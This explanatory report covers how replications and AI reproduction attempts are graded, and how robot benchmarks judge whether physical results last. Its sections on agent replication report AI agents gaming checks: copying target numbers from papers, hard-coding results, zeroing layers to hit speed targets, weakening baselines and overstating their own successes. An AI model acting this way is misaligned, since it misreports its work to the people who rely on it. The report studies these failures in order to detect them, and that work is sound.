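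The developers responded formally in January 2026 with an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had assessed that work. The developers removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. They confirmed 36 of these and classed four as inconclusive.

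The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and it reports a success rate of 63%. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so much of the original disagreement was about what the laboratory was supposed to make. The paper no longer claims dozens of new materials. Its claim that an automated laboratory can make most of the compounds on a list still holds, although many samples contain prominent by-products.

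Leeman and colleagues tested analytic robustness using the original patterns, without making the compounds again. The correction also relies on those patterns. A replication that repeated both the recipes and the automated analysis would probably have given the same wrong labels, since the same powder produces the same peaks. A useful replication would add a measurement to distinguish between the competing explanations. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026), the A-Lab still runs, about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and people still have to verify its results.

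### Turning replication into a grade

The customer should choose who replicates the work. The worker would be tempted to pick a friend, and a rival might be glad to see the result fail. The customer should pick which results to replicate only after the work is delivered, as with random audits of code.

SCORE's procedure is a good model for the next step. Each replication team wrote down its design and analysis plan, and an independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including an original author if one was willing. The team registered the approved plan publicly before starting.

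The plan needs a criterion for success, and the best one depends on what the customer will do with the answer. Suppose a school authority will buy the reading app only if it raises scores by at least 2 points. It could use three grades:

- *Supported*: the estimate is at least 2 points and the whole 95% interval is above zero.
- *Contradicted*: the whole interval is below 2 points.
- *Inconclusive*: anything else.

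Both invented replications are inconclusive under this rule. The larger one shows that the app probably has some effect, but not whether the effect is large enough to make the app worth buying.

A replication's sample size should be based on the smallest effect that matters rather than the original estimate. If scores vary as much as they did in the original study, a replication needs about 1,160 pupils for a 90% chance of detecting a 4-point gain. For a 2-point gain it needs about 4,600, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

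A failed replication should count more against a result when the replication had higher power. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a replication of a false claim succeeds 2.5% of the time by chance. If a replication with 90% power fails, the probability that the claim is true drops to about 9%. If the power is only 65%, the probability drops to 26%, and a second failure at that power lowers it to 11%. A single failure at low power is therefore a good reason to run another replication, but not enough to justify refusing payment.

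Grades are fairer to a worker when they cover many results. If 20 sound results each go through a replication with 90% power, about two will fail. Six or more failures would happen by chance only about one time in 90, so a worker with that record probably has a problem.

### When the replicator may be at fault

A worker whose result fails to replicate can reasonably object that the replicator did something wrong. Tyner and colleagues accept that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false, because the replicator may have been unlucky or made a mistake, or the two studies may have differed in a way nobody thought important. Their example is a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which of Obama's features mattered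 to the original claim.

Most of the argument about which conditions matter should take place before anyone knows the outcome. The worker can review the replication plan and list the conditions that the result requires, such as pupils under nine or a teacher in the room. If the replication meets those conditions and still fails, any condition proposed afterwards is a new claim that needs its own test. Otherwise, a worker could explain away every failure by adding another condition.

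The customer can also test the replicator's competence by adding a well-established effect to the study and disregarding the replication if that effect doesn't appear. Bertran and colleagues similarly checked their short descriptions before the real rebuild. One agent compared the description with the explorer's code to find missing details, and another wrote a trial program from the description alone to expose ambiguities.

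Sometimes the objection is correct and the result is still fragile for the customer's purposes. If a reading app works only when its inventors run the lessons, the result may be a real scientific finding, but a school authority can't use the app. The grade should then show that the result depends on the original team, not that it is false.

### Costs and shared mistakes

The effort these checks take varies widely. Rebuilding a model from a description takes an agent at most three attempts, while the original search takes up to several hundred, and Bertran and colleagues limited each GPU training run to between five and ten minutes. Robustness testing needed more than four analysts for every claim. Collecting new data usually takes the most effort, and the SCORE programme as a whole involved 865 researchers.

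Using existing data can make replication easier. In SCORE, the success rate was similar for papers tested on existing independent data (51.4%) and papers tested on newly collected data (47.8%), though the two groups covered different kinds of research. Existing data can't help with a new app that nobody else has tried.

Predictions can help researchers decide which results to replicate first. The Center for Open Science reports that human forecasts collected by two methods correctly predicted SCORE's replication outcomes 76% and 78% of the time. None of the programme's three automated systems was consistently effective. SCORE began in 2019, so those systems may be a poor guide to what current language models can do.

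Even a large and careful replication can confirm a false conclusion if it shares a bias with the original. Suppose the reading test consists mostly of words that the app drills. Pupils who use the app will score higher in every school and country, whether or not they have become better readers. Re-execution, re-implementation and most re-analyses will confirm the gain because they rely on the same test. To expose the problem, a replicator has to change what the studies share, for example by testing the pupils on words the app has never shown them.

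## How far AI agents can be trusted to do the replicating

Replication is expensive mainly because skilled people do it. AI agents can install software, debug code and run experiments for a few dollars per paper. Whether they can replace those people depends on what a customer can conclude when an agent confirms a result or fails to.

### When an agent cannot reproduce a paper

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Before any agent started, they set a limit on computing time for each paper and picked one result to reproduce, from the experiment that needed the fewest resources but still supported the paper's main claim. For 62 papers, the agent's number had to fall within the tolerance the paper stated, or within 5% if it stated none. Most of the other targets required the agent to beat a baseline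 or clear a threshold.

The papers fall into three groups, depending on what their authors released.

| Released material | What the agent has to do | Best agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 41% of 34 papers | 23% |
| Code and data | Train the model | 27% of 33 papers | 22% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% of 33 papers | 10% |

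DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best rate in the first group, Muse Spark 1.2 had the best in the third, and the two tied in the second. The other agents were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so they did not test some stronger models that could well have done better. Each agent tried each paper only once, and 14 successes on 34 papers give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

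Even so, the best agent failed on 20 of the 34 papers for which the researchers had confirmed that everything needed was available. So a failed attempt by such an agent is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 90% of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 45% of the sound ones and none of the others. After one failure, the probability that a paper is sound falls only from 90% to 83%. A second failure by a similar agent may add little, because agents tend to get stuck on the same difficult papers.

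Of the 327 failed attempts, 76 ran the right experiment and missed the target. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so these misses could come from the agent, chance, different hardware or a fault in the paper. Most of the other failures are weak evidence about the claim. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46, it ran the wrong experiment. Computing time was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of their allowance.

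People have reproduced a larger share of papers with as little material. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. Those were different papers, but the result suggests the 15% in the third group reflects the agents' limits more than the papers' faults.

### Why agents did better on social science

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates. Agents received the original data and code for 54 papers and had to complete 221 tasks, such as finding a particular coefficient. Over three runs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 answered an average of 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. If a paper counts only when every answer is right, the rates fall to 78.0% and 35.8%.

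The tasks used by Alizadeh and colleagues were easier than the machine-learning tasks in several ways. The researchers first ran all the code themselves and dropped any paper whose code did not regenerate at least two of its figures or tables. Apart from ten tasks with missing data, they kept only results that were identical in three manual runs. Every paper therefore had working code, and the agent only had to get it running on another machine. Many of the machine-learning tasks required training a neural network, and some required writing the method from scratch.

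The two studies also used different agents, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the tasks. The agent clearly matters, because Codex did far worse than Claude Code on identical material. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because it couldn't install a missing package or correct a file path that existed only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code fixed every problem of this kind.

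A failed replication is stronger evidence against a result when the agent rarely fails on sound work. If the agent succeeds on 93% of sound results, one failure would lower the probability that the result in the earlier example is sound from 90% to about 39%. That calculation is valid only if the new paper resembles those used to measure the agent's success rate, and a paper with undocumented steps and untested code does not resemble them.

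Details that identify a paper can inflate an agent's success rate. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested both agents on 28 social-science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. With titles and authors' names visible, both agents got every answer right. Without those details, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have looked up or recalled some of the published answers.

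### Recognising claims that do not replicate

An agent tested only on reproducible papers can score well by always reporting success. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes claims that failed to replicate. It uses 19 claims that human teams in SCORE had tested on new data, of which 14 had replicated and five had not. (One passage in the paper gives four and 15, but only the 14–5 split fits its scores.) The agents received the new data and the human teams' code, ran the analysis and judged whether each claim met the criterion for replication.

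The published scores imply these counts:

| Model | Failed claims recognised (of 5) | Replicated claims confirmed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 10 |
| o3 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 4 |

GPT-5 recognised all five failures but did not confirm four claims that had replicated, so four of its nine negative verdicts were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 79%. A program that always answered "replicated" would have scored 74% without detecting any failures, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these agents. With only five failures in the sample, detecting all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 50%. All four models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

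An agent could run the analysis well and still reach the wrong conclusion. An AI grader scored o3's execution of the analyses at 96 out of 100, but o3 reached the right conclusion on only 11 of the 19 claims. Some errors arose because the agents converted code from other languages into Python, which made it easier to run but sometimes changed the results.

The agents also did not have to do much of the work that makes replication expensive. In a separate test, they had to find suitable new data on the internet. GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources for 12 of the 19 claims, but found every required source for only three. Every claim came from an observational study, so no agent had to recruit participants or run an experiment.

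### How to grade an attempt

The simplest grading method compares the agent's number with the published one. It is easy and objective, but it can pass an attempt that doesn't test the claim. For example, one of the NeurIPS papers introduced a change to language models called LayerNorm Scaling, which lowered a model's perplexity, an error measure, from 26.73 to 25.76. These numbers are within 5% of each other, so an agent that never applied the change could still have passed a check with a 5% margin.

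That nearly happened, because a naming mismatch in the released code kept the program from switching the change on. The agent noticed, repaired the code and got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The attempt counted as a successful reproduction, although the improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. A target for the difference between the two models would have exposed the problem. The agent ran each version only once, so the small difference doesn't refute the paper either.

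With a rubric, or list of things to look for, a grader can assess more than a single number. PaperBench, which also re-runs the submitted code, uses rubrics that its developers wrote with the original papers' authors. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) generated theirs automatically in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Their agents had one hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate a figure that the researchers had removed from a paper. Few full-size experiments fit within those limits, so a scaled-down version could still earn a good score. An AI judge inspected the code and logs and scored the figure's appearance, support for the claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing time, and honesty.

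Experts don't agree closely on what makes a good replication. Falck and colleagues had people with doctoral-level training rank several attempts to replicate the same figure, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Two experts agreed at 0.30, and an AI judge agreed with the experts at 0.19. Two runs of the judge agreed at 0.66, which makes it far more consistent than the experts but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers deliberately picked figures on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary figures.

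The most thorough of these methods is to trace each number to the run that produced it. In RECLAIM, Claude Sonnet 5 audited the agent's final report, treating its claims as unverified. It checked that the agent had run the right experiment on the right data, and recalculated scores from saved outputs when the logs were inconclusive. A serious breach, such as reporting a number copied from the paper, reduced the grade to zero.

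The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 successes, but the auditor confirmed 27 of its attempts.

Three people then graded all 396 attempts that had started, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. If the human verdicts are treated as correct, the auditor's F1 score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the auditor's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the auditor also passed. The auditor passed 73 attempts. If the people also passed 73, an F1 of 0.82 means they rejected about 13 of the auditor's passes and passed about 13 attempts that it had failed.

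PaperBench reports an almost identical F1 of 0.83 for its AI grader, but that figure measures agreement on individual rubric items. Mistakes on separate items can partly cancel out in a paper's total score, whereas a mistake about a whole attempt changes the result. The two figures therefore don't show that the graders are equally reliable, and neither figure measures how often two people would agree.

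The auditor could also be too strict. One agent evaluated a released object-detection model and got exactly the score in the paper, 46.3%. The auditor failed the attempt because the target described training the model. But Salunkhe and colleagues define the first group as papers where the agent only has to run or evaluate the released material, so this looks like a false failure.

Forged logs are a bigger weakness. The auditor never repeats an experiment, and the agents could edit their log folder without the system detecting it. The protected log described earlier for re-runs would fix this.

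### Replications that only look successful

An agent asked to match a known result can most easily fake success by copying that result. Alizadeh and colleagues' tests of Claude Code and Codex included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data were missing. Without the paper, both agents correctly reported this every time. With the paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents often took the expected number from the text.

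The researchers also tried a prompt that encouraged agents to look for defensible analyses that agreed with the published findings. With this prompt, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The prompt seems to have lowered Codex's accuracy, but Claude Code did no worse than with the paper alone. There were only ten tasks, so small differences are weak evidence.

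Copying can also happen after a real experiment. In nine of the RECLAIM attempts, the main failure was that the agent ran the right experiment and missed the target, then reported a passing number from a file that came with the authors' code. The agents knew the number they had to match. Withholding that number removes much of the temptation to copy, so Falck and colleagues removed it from the paper. Their rules also ban downloading the original paper, using code derived from it and working out the missing data from the rest of the text.

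Hard-coding is harder to spot because the program really runs. One figure in the study by Falck and colleagues came from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring a game world. The figure tests whether those skills help with new tasks. Claude wrote the skills by hand, including those that solved the test tasks, so its program never tested whether learning worked. In another experiment, Codex was supposed to train a neural network to produce a rhythm. It steered the network towards the right answer through its starting values and extra training signals, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result.

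An agent can also replace the method with something that reaches the target more easily. One NeurIPS paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers with a simpler calculation. An agent implemented the method faithfully but missed the target speed, so it made those layers return zeros, which is faster but bypasses the method. The auditor disqualified the attempt. Substitutions like this may be a bigger problem than crude copying. The auditor raised 134 flags for a wrong data split, scale or dataset, but only five for numbers copied from a paper's text and one for a hard-coded constant.

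A weakened baseline can also make a method look good, and this can happen by accident. In one RECLAIM attempt, the agent's version of a baseline scored 54.2% instead of the published 61.4%, and the agent continued without fixing it. A new method that scored 58% would have looked like an improvement despite falling short of the published baseline. In another attempt, the agent's own time limit cut the baseline's training short. An inspector should check that the baseline reproduces its published score before looking at the improvement, and that both methods received the same amount of training and tuning.

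An agent can also make a new method look better than it is by choosing random seeds after seeing the scores, then reporting the best seed for the new method and the average for the baseline. The inspector can prevent this by fixing the seeds in advance and requiring the results for all of them. Under the RECLAIM rubric, a single unseeded run scores slightly lower but still counts as a success if its result falls within the tolerance.

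The basic rules that Falck and colleagues gave their agents ban fabrication and hard-coding but don't mention weak baselines or seeds. The researchers later had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite Codex's instructions over 24 rounds, using earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final version forbids handicapping a baseline, or choosing seeds, data splits or stopping points after seeing the results. It barely raised Codex's average score, but that score covers much more than honesty, so the result doesn't show whether the new bans worked.

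Training changed the agents' behaviour more than the new instructions did. Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, to direct Codex, and rewarded it according to the AI judge's scores. In the rhythm experiment, Faraday stopped Codex from building the network by hand and found a way to train the network instead. The judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of figures from fields outside its training. Some of that lead may come from Faraday learning what the judge scores highly.

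Experts who didn't know which agent had produced which attempt put Faraday ahead of both rivals in 29 of 41 rankings. But the researchers had chosen only attempts on which the judge gave Faraday a clear lead. The rankings therefore support the judge when it finds a large difference, but don't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

### What an attempt costs

The 396 attempts in RECLAIM cost $4,835, or $12.21 each. The average attempt used 4.8 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU priced at $2 an hour. GPU time made up 78% of the total, and running the agents' language models made up the rest. Each confirmed reproduction cost $66, counting the failed attempts.

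MiniMax-M2.7 was the cheapest agent per attempt, at about $6, but it cost about $61 per confirmed reproduction, more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about $14 per attempt and $50 per confirmed reproduction. Larger experiments could cost more, and agents succeeded at them less often. Only one of the 48 attempts with the largest allowance, 96 GPU-hours, succeeded.

Human checking can cost more than the attempt being checked. Falck and colleagues paid each expert £150, before bonuses, to rank either three or six attempts, which is £50 or £25 per attempt. Each attempt had used at most a seventh of a GPU-hour and had also incurred language model costs.

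These prices make it reasonable to let an agent try first and save people's time for the results that need it. At DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average cost, attempting 100 papers with code, data and models would cost about $1,400 and yield about 41 apparent successes. If people would reject 18% of those, about seven would be wrong, so someone should check at least a random sample. A stronger agent or a person should try the other 59 papers before anyone calls them irreproducible. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of a 2026 reproduction challenge at ICML, another machine-learning conference, re-verified every case in which an agent claimed to have shown a paper to be false.

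## Checking whether a physical result lasts

An inspector can check a stack of bowls only by looking at it, because there is no code to re-run. The verdict may depend on when the inspector looks and for how long.

### Success at one moment and success that lasts

Like *ManipScope*, many robot benchmarks count an attempt as a success if the goal condition holds at any moment. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) gives an evaluation program for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The program uses the same rule and ends the attempt as soon as the condition becomes true, so nobody sees what the robot would have done next.

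*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for robots that learn from an AI model's judgement of their progress. To test whether those judgements match reality, it compares the highest progress the model predicted with the highest true reward the robot achieved. A maximum never falls, so a robot that closes a drawer and then knocks it open again still gets full credit for closing it.

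Any-time rules do have advantages. Stopping early saves computing time, and it avoids penalising a robot that nobody taught to stop.

In an older study, *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of rule matters. They used three-fingered robots that either pushed a cube to a mark or lifted it to a set position. For each attempt, they recorded whether the cube was at its goal at each instant, at any time and at the end, as well as the share of time it spent there. They counted only the end state as success, because a cube can pass through the goal by accident. The table shows the results for their best controllers in simulation and on the real robots.

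| Task | At goal at any time | At goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated | 95% | 95% |
| Pushing, real | 98% | 92% |
| Lifting, simulated | 97% | 87% |
| Lifting, real | 87% | 67% |

The robot reached the goal but then failed to hold it in one in five real lifting attempts, compared with one in ten in simulation. Vibrating fingers and noisy estimates of the cube's position made a real cube hard to hold, so a simulated test may underestimate how often results fail to last.

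Checking the end state still covers only one moment. Suppose a robot has ten seconds to push a ball to within 20 mm of a mark, and a camera measures the ball's distance from the mark once a second. The margin is 20 mm minus that distance.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (mm) | 60 | 35 | 12 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 23 | 15 |
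| Margin (mm) | −40 | −15 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 6 | −3 | 5 |

If the ball only has to be in range once, the attempt succeeds at second 3. It also succeeds if only the final position counts, because the ball is 15 mm from the mark at second 10. The ball is in range in 60% of the readings. But if it has to be in range for all of the last three readings, the attempt fails, because the ball is 23 mm away at second 9.

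### Settling time and the settling test

Control engineers use the term *settling time* for how long a system takes to enter a tolerance band around its final value and stay there. The band is usually 2% or 5% of the change. If an arm moves 100 mm and swings back and forth around its new position, its settling time with a 2% band lasts until it comes within 2 mm of that position for the last time.

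The ball last enters its band at second 10, when the recording stops, so its settling time is unknown. No recording of finite length can prove that an object will stay put for good. A settling test therefore requires the goal to hold for a fixed window. If *m*(*t*) is the margin at time *t*, the window starts at *s* and its length is *W*, the test computes

ρ = min *m*(*t*), for *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *s* + *W*

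and the result passes if ρ is greater than zero. In other words, the margin must stay positive at every step. For the last three readings of the ball, ρ is −3 mm.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit call ρ the *robustness score*. Their tool, SPECOLA, calculates it from a simulator's internal data while a robot works. The size of the score shows how narrowly the result passed or failed. An any-time rule uses the largest margin, which is +12 mm for the ball, instead of the smallest.

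If a goal has several conditions, *m*(*t*) is the smallest of their margins at that time. The sign of the score doesn't depend on the units, but its size does. Anyone comparing scores should therefore first put distances and angles on a common scale, for example by dividing each margin by its tolerance.

### Forty-seven successes, one second later

An experiment by Mensah and Kress-Gazit provides the most direct evidence that any-time success can be fragile. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, an AI model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. The LIBERO benchmark counts a success when each mug touches its plate and the mug's centre is less than 30 mm horizontally from the plate's centre. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts.

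Mensah and Kress-Gazit then re-ran the 47 successes and let the model keep control for one more second. Each re-run matched the original exactly up to the moment of success. The goal held for the whole extra second in only 16 re-runs. Counting only those 16 as successes would lower the success rate from 94% to 32%.

In one attempt, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug another 26.5 mm. The benchmark had recorded a success in the middle of a movement, because its rule doesn't require the robot to let go.

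Some of the other 31 attempts may still have ended well. An attempt would fail if the robot lifted the mug to adjust it and put it down properly two seconds later, after the re-run had ended, or if the mug bounced and lost contact with the plate for a twentieth of a second. Mensah and Kress-Gazit conclude only that some successes were premature and that some of these attempts may deserve to count as failures. The mugs in the 16 attempts that held might not have stayed in place either, since a mug still in a motionless gripper would also have met the condition.

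A better procedure lets the robot finish and moves the arm clear before starting the observation window. Freezing the robot at the moment of success would make the test worse, because a gripper that can't move will hold a mug over its plate indefinitely. RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark in the same study, partly follows this procedure by giving full marks for stacking three bowls only if the bottom bowl rests stably and the robot has returned to its starting position.

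### A rule for released objects

SafeManip's rule that released objects must settle sets exact limits. Huang and colleagues start the clock when a grasp ends, whether the robot let go deliberately or dropped the object. Within five seconds, the object must meet all of these conditions at once:

- A suitable surface or container supports it. For food, the floor doesn't count.
- It moves at less than 5 cm per second relative to its support, so an object lying still in a moving basket passes.
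- It turns at less than 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) per second relative to its support.
- The gripper is more than 1 cm away.

A single reading that meets these conditions is enough, and readings come every twentieth of a second, so the rule is weaker than a settling test. A cup rocking on its base is almost motionless at the end of each swing, so it can pass at that instant and then tip over. An object sliding at a steady 4 cm per second would also count as settled, although it would travel 20 cm in five seconds.

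In the May 2026 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues tested six AI models and training variants on 50 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The release rule applied to 38 of the tasks, and the models broke it in 37.5% to 44.6% of attempts. Robots dropped objects too early, missed the target, chose unsuitable surfaces or left objects close to an edge.

These rates include failed attempts, so the rate among successful ones is probably lower. A revised version used more detailed rules and a partly different set of models. In that version, successful attempts broke a safety rule on 0.7% to 4.1% of the occasions when one applied. The rate in failed attempts was 1.7 to about seven times as high.

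The revision also shows how much such figures depend on the wording of the rules. One model broke at least one rule in 71.8% of attempts in the first version and in 35.5% in the revision. Its success rate also rose, from 43.9% to 54.7%, so the rule changes may not explain the whole drop, but they were considerable. Under a literal reading of the original grasp rule, a robot failed if it was still holding an object correctly when the recording stopped.

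### Choosing the window

A settling test should specify how long the object may take to come to rest and how long it must then stay there. SafeManip allows five seconds for settling but then requires only one reading. The mug experiment required a full second of holding but allowed no time to settle. An inspector can set both limits by requiring that, within five seconds of release, the object begins a two-second period in which every margin stays positive.

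The time allowed for settling depends on how fast the motion dies away. If a swing shrinks exponentially from size *A*, the time it takes to fall to a tolerance *b* is

*t* = τ ln(*A*/*b*)

where τ is the time in which the swing shrinks to 37% of its size. A hanging tool that starts with a 100 mm swing, has a τ of two seconds and must come within 5 mm needs about six seconds. A five-second limit would reject it even if the robot had hung it perfectly.

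The holding time depends on how quickly the failure would appear. A thin 20 cm rod that starts 0.1 degrees from vertical and pivots freely on its base takes about 0.8 seconds to tilt by 45 degrees. If it starts a hundred times closer to vertical, it still takes only about 1.3 seconds. Two seconds is therefore enough to catch most unsupported objects of that size that will tip over by themselves. A ball on a slight slope or a bag slumping off a shelf can take much longer.

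When the physics is too complicated to calculate, the inspector can make some poor placements on purpose, record how long each takes to fail, and choose an observation window longer than nearly all of those times. Measuring good placements also helps. Huang and colleagues found that false signs of movement or stillness lasted one or two readings, while every real period of stability lasted at least seven. They therefore required five consecutive readings before treating a settled object as unstable again.

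Huang and colleagues had no such natural gap to help them choose their five-second limit. Among the objects that took longest to settle, 22% had not settled when the recording ended, and the researchers argue that a longer limit would only delay rejecting those. But the other 78% did eventually settle, so a five-second limit also rejects some sound placements that settle slowly. An inspector who cares only about the final state should allow more time.

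### Choosing the thresholds

A poorly chosen distance threshold can matter as much as the window. The benchmark counted five of 50 attempts at the two-mug task by another model, π0.5, as failures. All five missed the分 threshold by less than 4 mm, and both mugs were resting on their plates. These attempts were successes by the ordinary meaning of the instruction, and counting them as such raises the model's success rate from 90% to 100%. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found them by reviewing attempts with scores close to zero, which is much faster than watching every recording.

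The tolerance should depend on the purpose of the work. If a mug can sit anywhere on a plate, the limit is how far it can move before it overhangs the rim. A part that another machine will pick up may need to be within a millimetre of its intended position.

Measurement noise limits how strict the test can be. Suppose an object is 5 mm inside its tolerance, and each camera reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A single reading will wrongly place the object outside the tolerance 0.6% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such reading is about 12% over 20 readings and 71% over 200. With a longer window or a faster camera, the test therefore rejects more sound results unless the inspector smooths the readings or ignores very short violations.

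Noise affects speed even more. At 20 readings per second, SafeManip's limit of 5 cm per second corresponds to a movement of 2.5 mm between readings. With the same camera error, a stationary object would appear to move more than 2.5 mm along a single axis more than a third of the time. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem because their simulator supplies exact positions. On a real robot, the inspector would have to measure movement over a longer interval, such as half a second.

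A short violation is sometimes harmless, and the rule can allow for it. In a task of pressing a stove button, Mensah and Kress-Gazit first limited the contact force to 140 newtons, and 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successful attempts exceeded that limit. They then allowed forces of up to 280 newtons if they dropped below 140 within half a second, and only 15 attempts broke the new rule. A settling test can allow for a small bounce in the same way, provided the inspector sets the allowance before seeing the results.

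### Testing the test

Before using a settling test, the inspector should run it on scenes with known answers. The simplest is an untouched scene with the robot switched off. The full test must fail this scene because nobody has done the task. If the scene passes, the object may have started inside the tolerance, or the test may be checking only whether things are still.

An untouched scene would pass SafeManip's release rule, because it applies only after the robot has grasped something. That is acceptable for a safety rule but not for a test of completed work. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that a robot can have a low violation rate because it does very little. The inspector needs to check that the object has reached its goal, as well as checking for stillness.

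The second and third controls are an object a person has placed carefully, which should pass, and a cup left leaning on a saucer, which should fail. Repeating each control several times also shows whether the verdict changes between runs.

Huang and colleagues used recordings of people successfully steering the simulated robots as a control. In the kitchen simulator, their monitor reported violations in 0.73% of the rule checks on these recordings, compared with 6.6% for the AI models. Human review confirmed all 81 violations found in the recordings from two simulators, so false alarms seem rare there. The review also found that all 19 of the passes it covered were correct, but a sample that small is still compatible with up to about 15% of passes being wrong.

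They also varied seven thresholds one at a time, and six of them had no effect on any verdict on the human recordings. Attempts by AI models probably include more borderline placements, where the exact thresholds could matter more.

### Costs and robots that do not stop

In simulation, a short settling test adds little computing time. Running SPECOLA's monitors made each step of an attempt about 18% slower on average, mostly because the tool had to read the simulator's data. The extra second in the mug experiment added 20 steps, compared with a limit of 520 for a whole attempt.

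Real robots can't run faster than real time. The 2,400 lifting attempts that Gürtler and colleagues recorded with their best controller lasted 30 seconds each, or 20 hours in total. Ten more seconds per attempt would have added almost seven hours. An earlier study had allowed 60 seconds per attempt. Gürtler and colleagues chose 30 partly to avoid recordings that mostly showed a robot holding a cube still. The shorter limit also lowered the success rate, because robots often needed several tries to pick up the cube.

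A settling test can also wrongly fail a robot that completes the task but doesn't stop afterwards. If every training example ends at the moment of success, the model has no examples of what to do next and may reach for the mug again and knock it over. This is a real failure if the customer will keep the robot running, but the placement may have been sound if the customer will switch the robot off after each task.

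If the robot signals when it has finished, the inspector knows when to start the observation window. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose coding agents control robots by writing programs. The agents couldn't see the benchmark's success check and were told to work until the task was physically done, verify the result and then finish, so they had to decide for themselves when to stop.

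If a robot can't make this decision, the inspector can set a time limit and then run a fixed program that moves the arm away. The program shouldn't open the gripper, because letting go is part of the robot's task. If the robot is still holding the object when time runs out, the attempt is unfinished.

### What a settling test can miss

A short test can miss slow movement. A box that slides 0.02 mm per second down a slightly tilted shelf moves only 0.2 mm in ten seconds. If 4.8 mm of margin remains when the test ends, the box will use it up in another four minutes. Recording how the margin changes, as well as its smallest value, can reveal this creep, but only if the measurements are precise enough to detect a change of 0.2 mm.

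Other changes don't affect an object's position until the damage is done. A pipe joint that leaks one millilitre a minute loses about three drops in ten seconds, and a camera tracking the pipe's position will not detect them. Two parts joined with wet glue may stay together for an hour, then separate as the glue shrinks. A hinge can work on the first day and wear out within a month. Detecting these failures requires a different measurement, such as pressure or weight, or a much longer wait.

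An inspector can reduce the work by giving every result a short test and leaving only a random sample in place overnight. If all 30 results in a sample survive, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of results made in the same way would fail overnight. The overnight test doesn't detect failures that take a month to appear.

A coin standing on its edge can stay upright no matter how long it is left alone, so finding out how easily it falls requires a push or a shake.

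## Checking whether a physical result survives a disturbance

A coin on its edge is so narrowly balanced that a sideways push of less than a tenth of its weight will knock it over. A motionless object can also be fragile because it is loosely gripped. A robot arm may hold a chair by a single rung, for example, and drop it at the first jolt. In a simulator, an object may stay in place only because the software miscalculates contact forces, when a real object would slip.

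An inspector can detect a fragile physical result by disturbing it, waiting for the motion to stop, and then checking whether it still meets the goal. The outcome depends heavily on which disturbance the inspector chooses.

### The force that topples a bottle

Take a bottle that is 8 cm wide and weighs 10 newtons (about 1 kg), with its centre of mass 12 cm above the table. A sideways push at that height tends to turn the bottle over the far edge of its base, and the weight resists. The bottle starts to tip when the force reaches

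*F* = *W* × (*b*/2) / *h* = 10 × 4 / 12 ≈ 3.3 newtons

where *W* is the weight, *b* the width and *h* the height of the push. The bottle therefore passes a 3-newton test and fails a 4-newton test.

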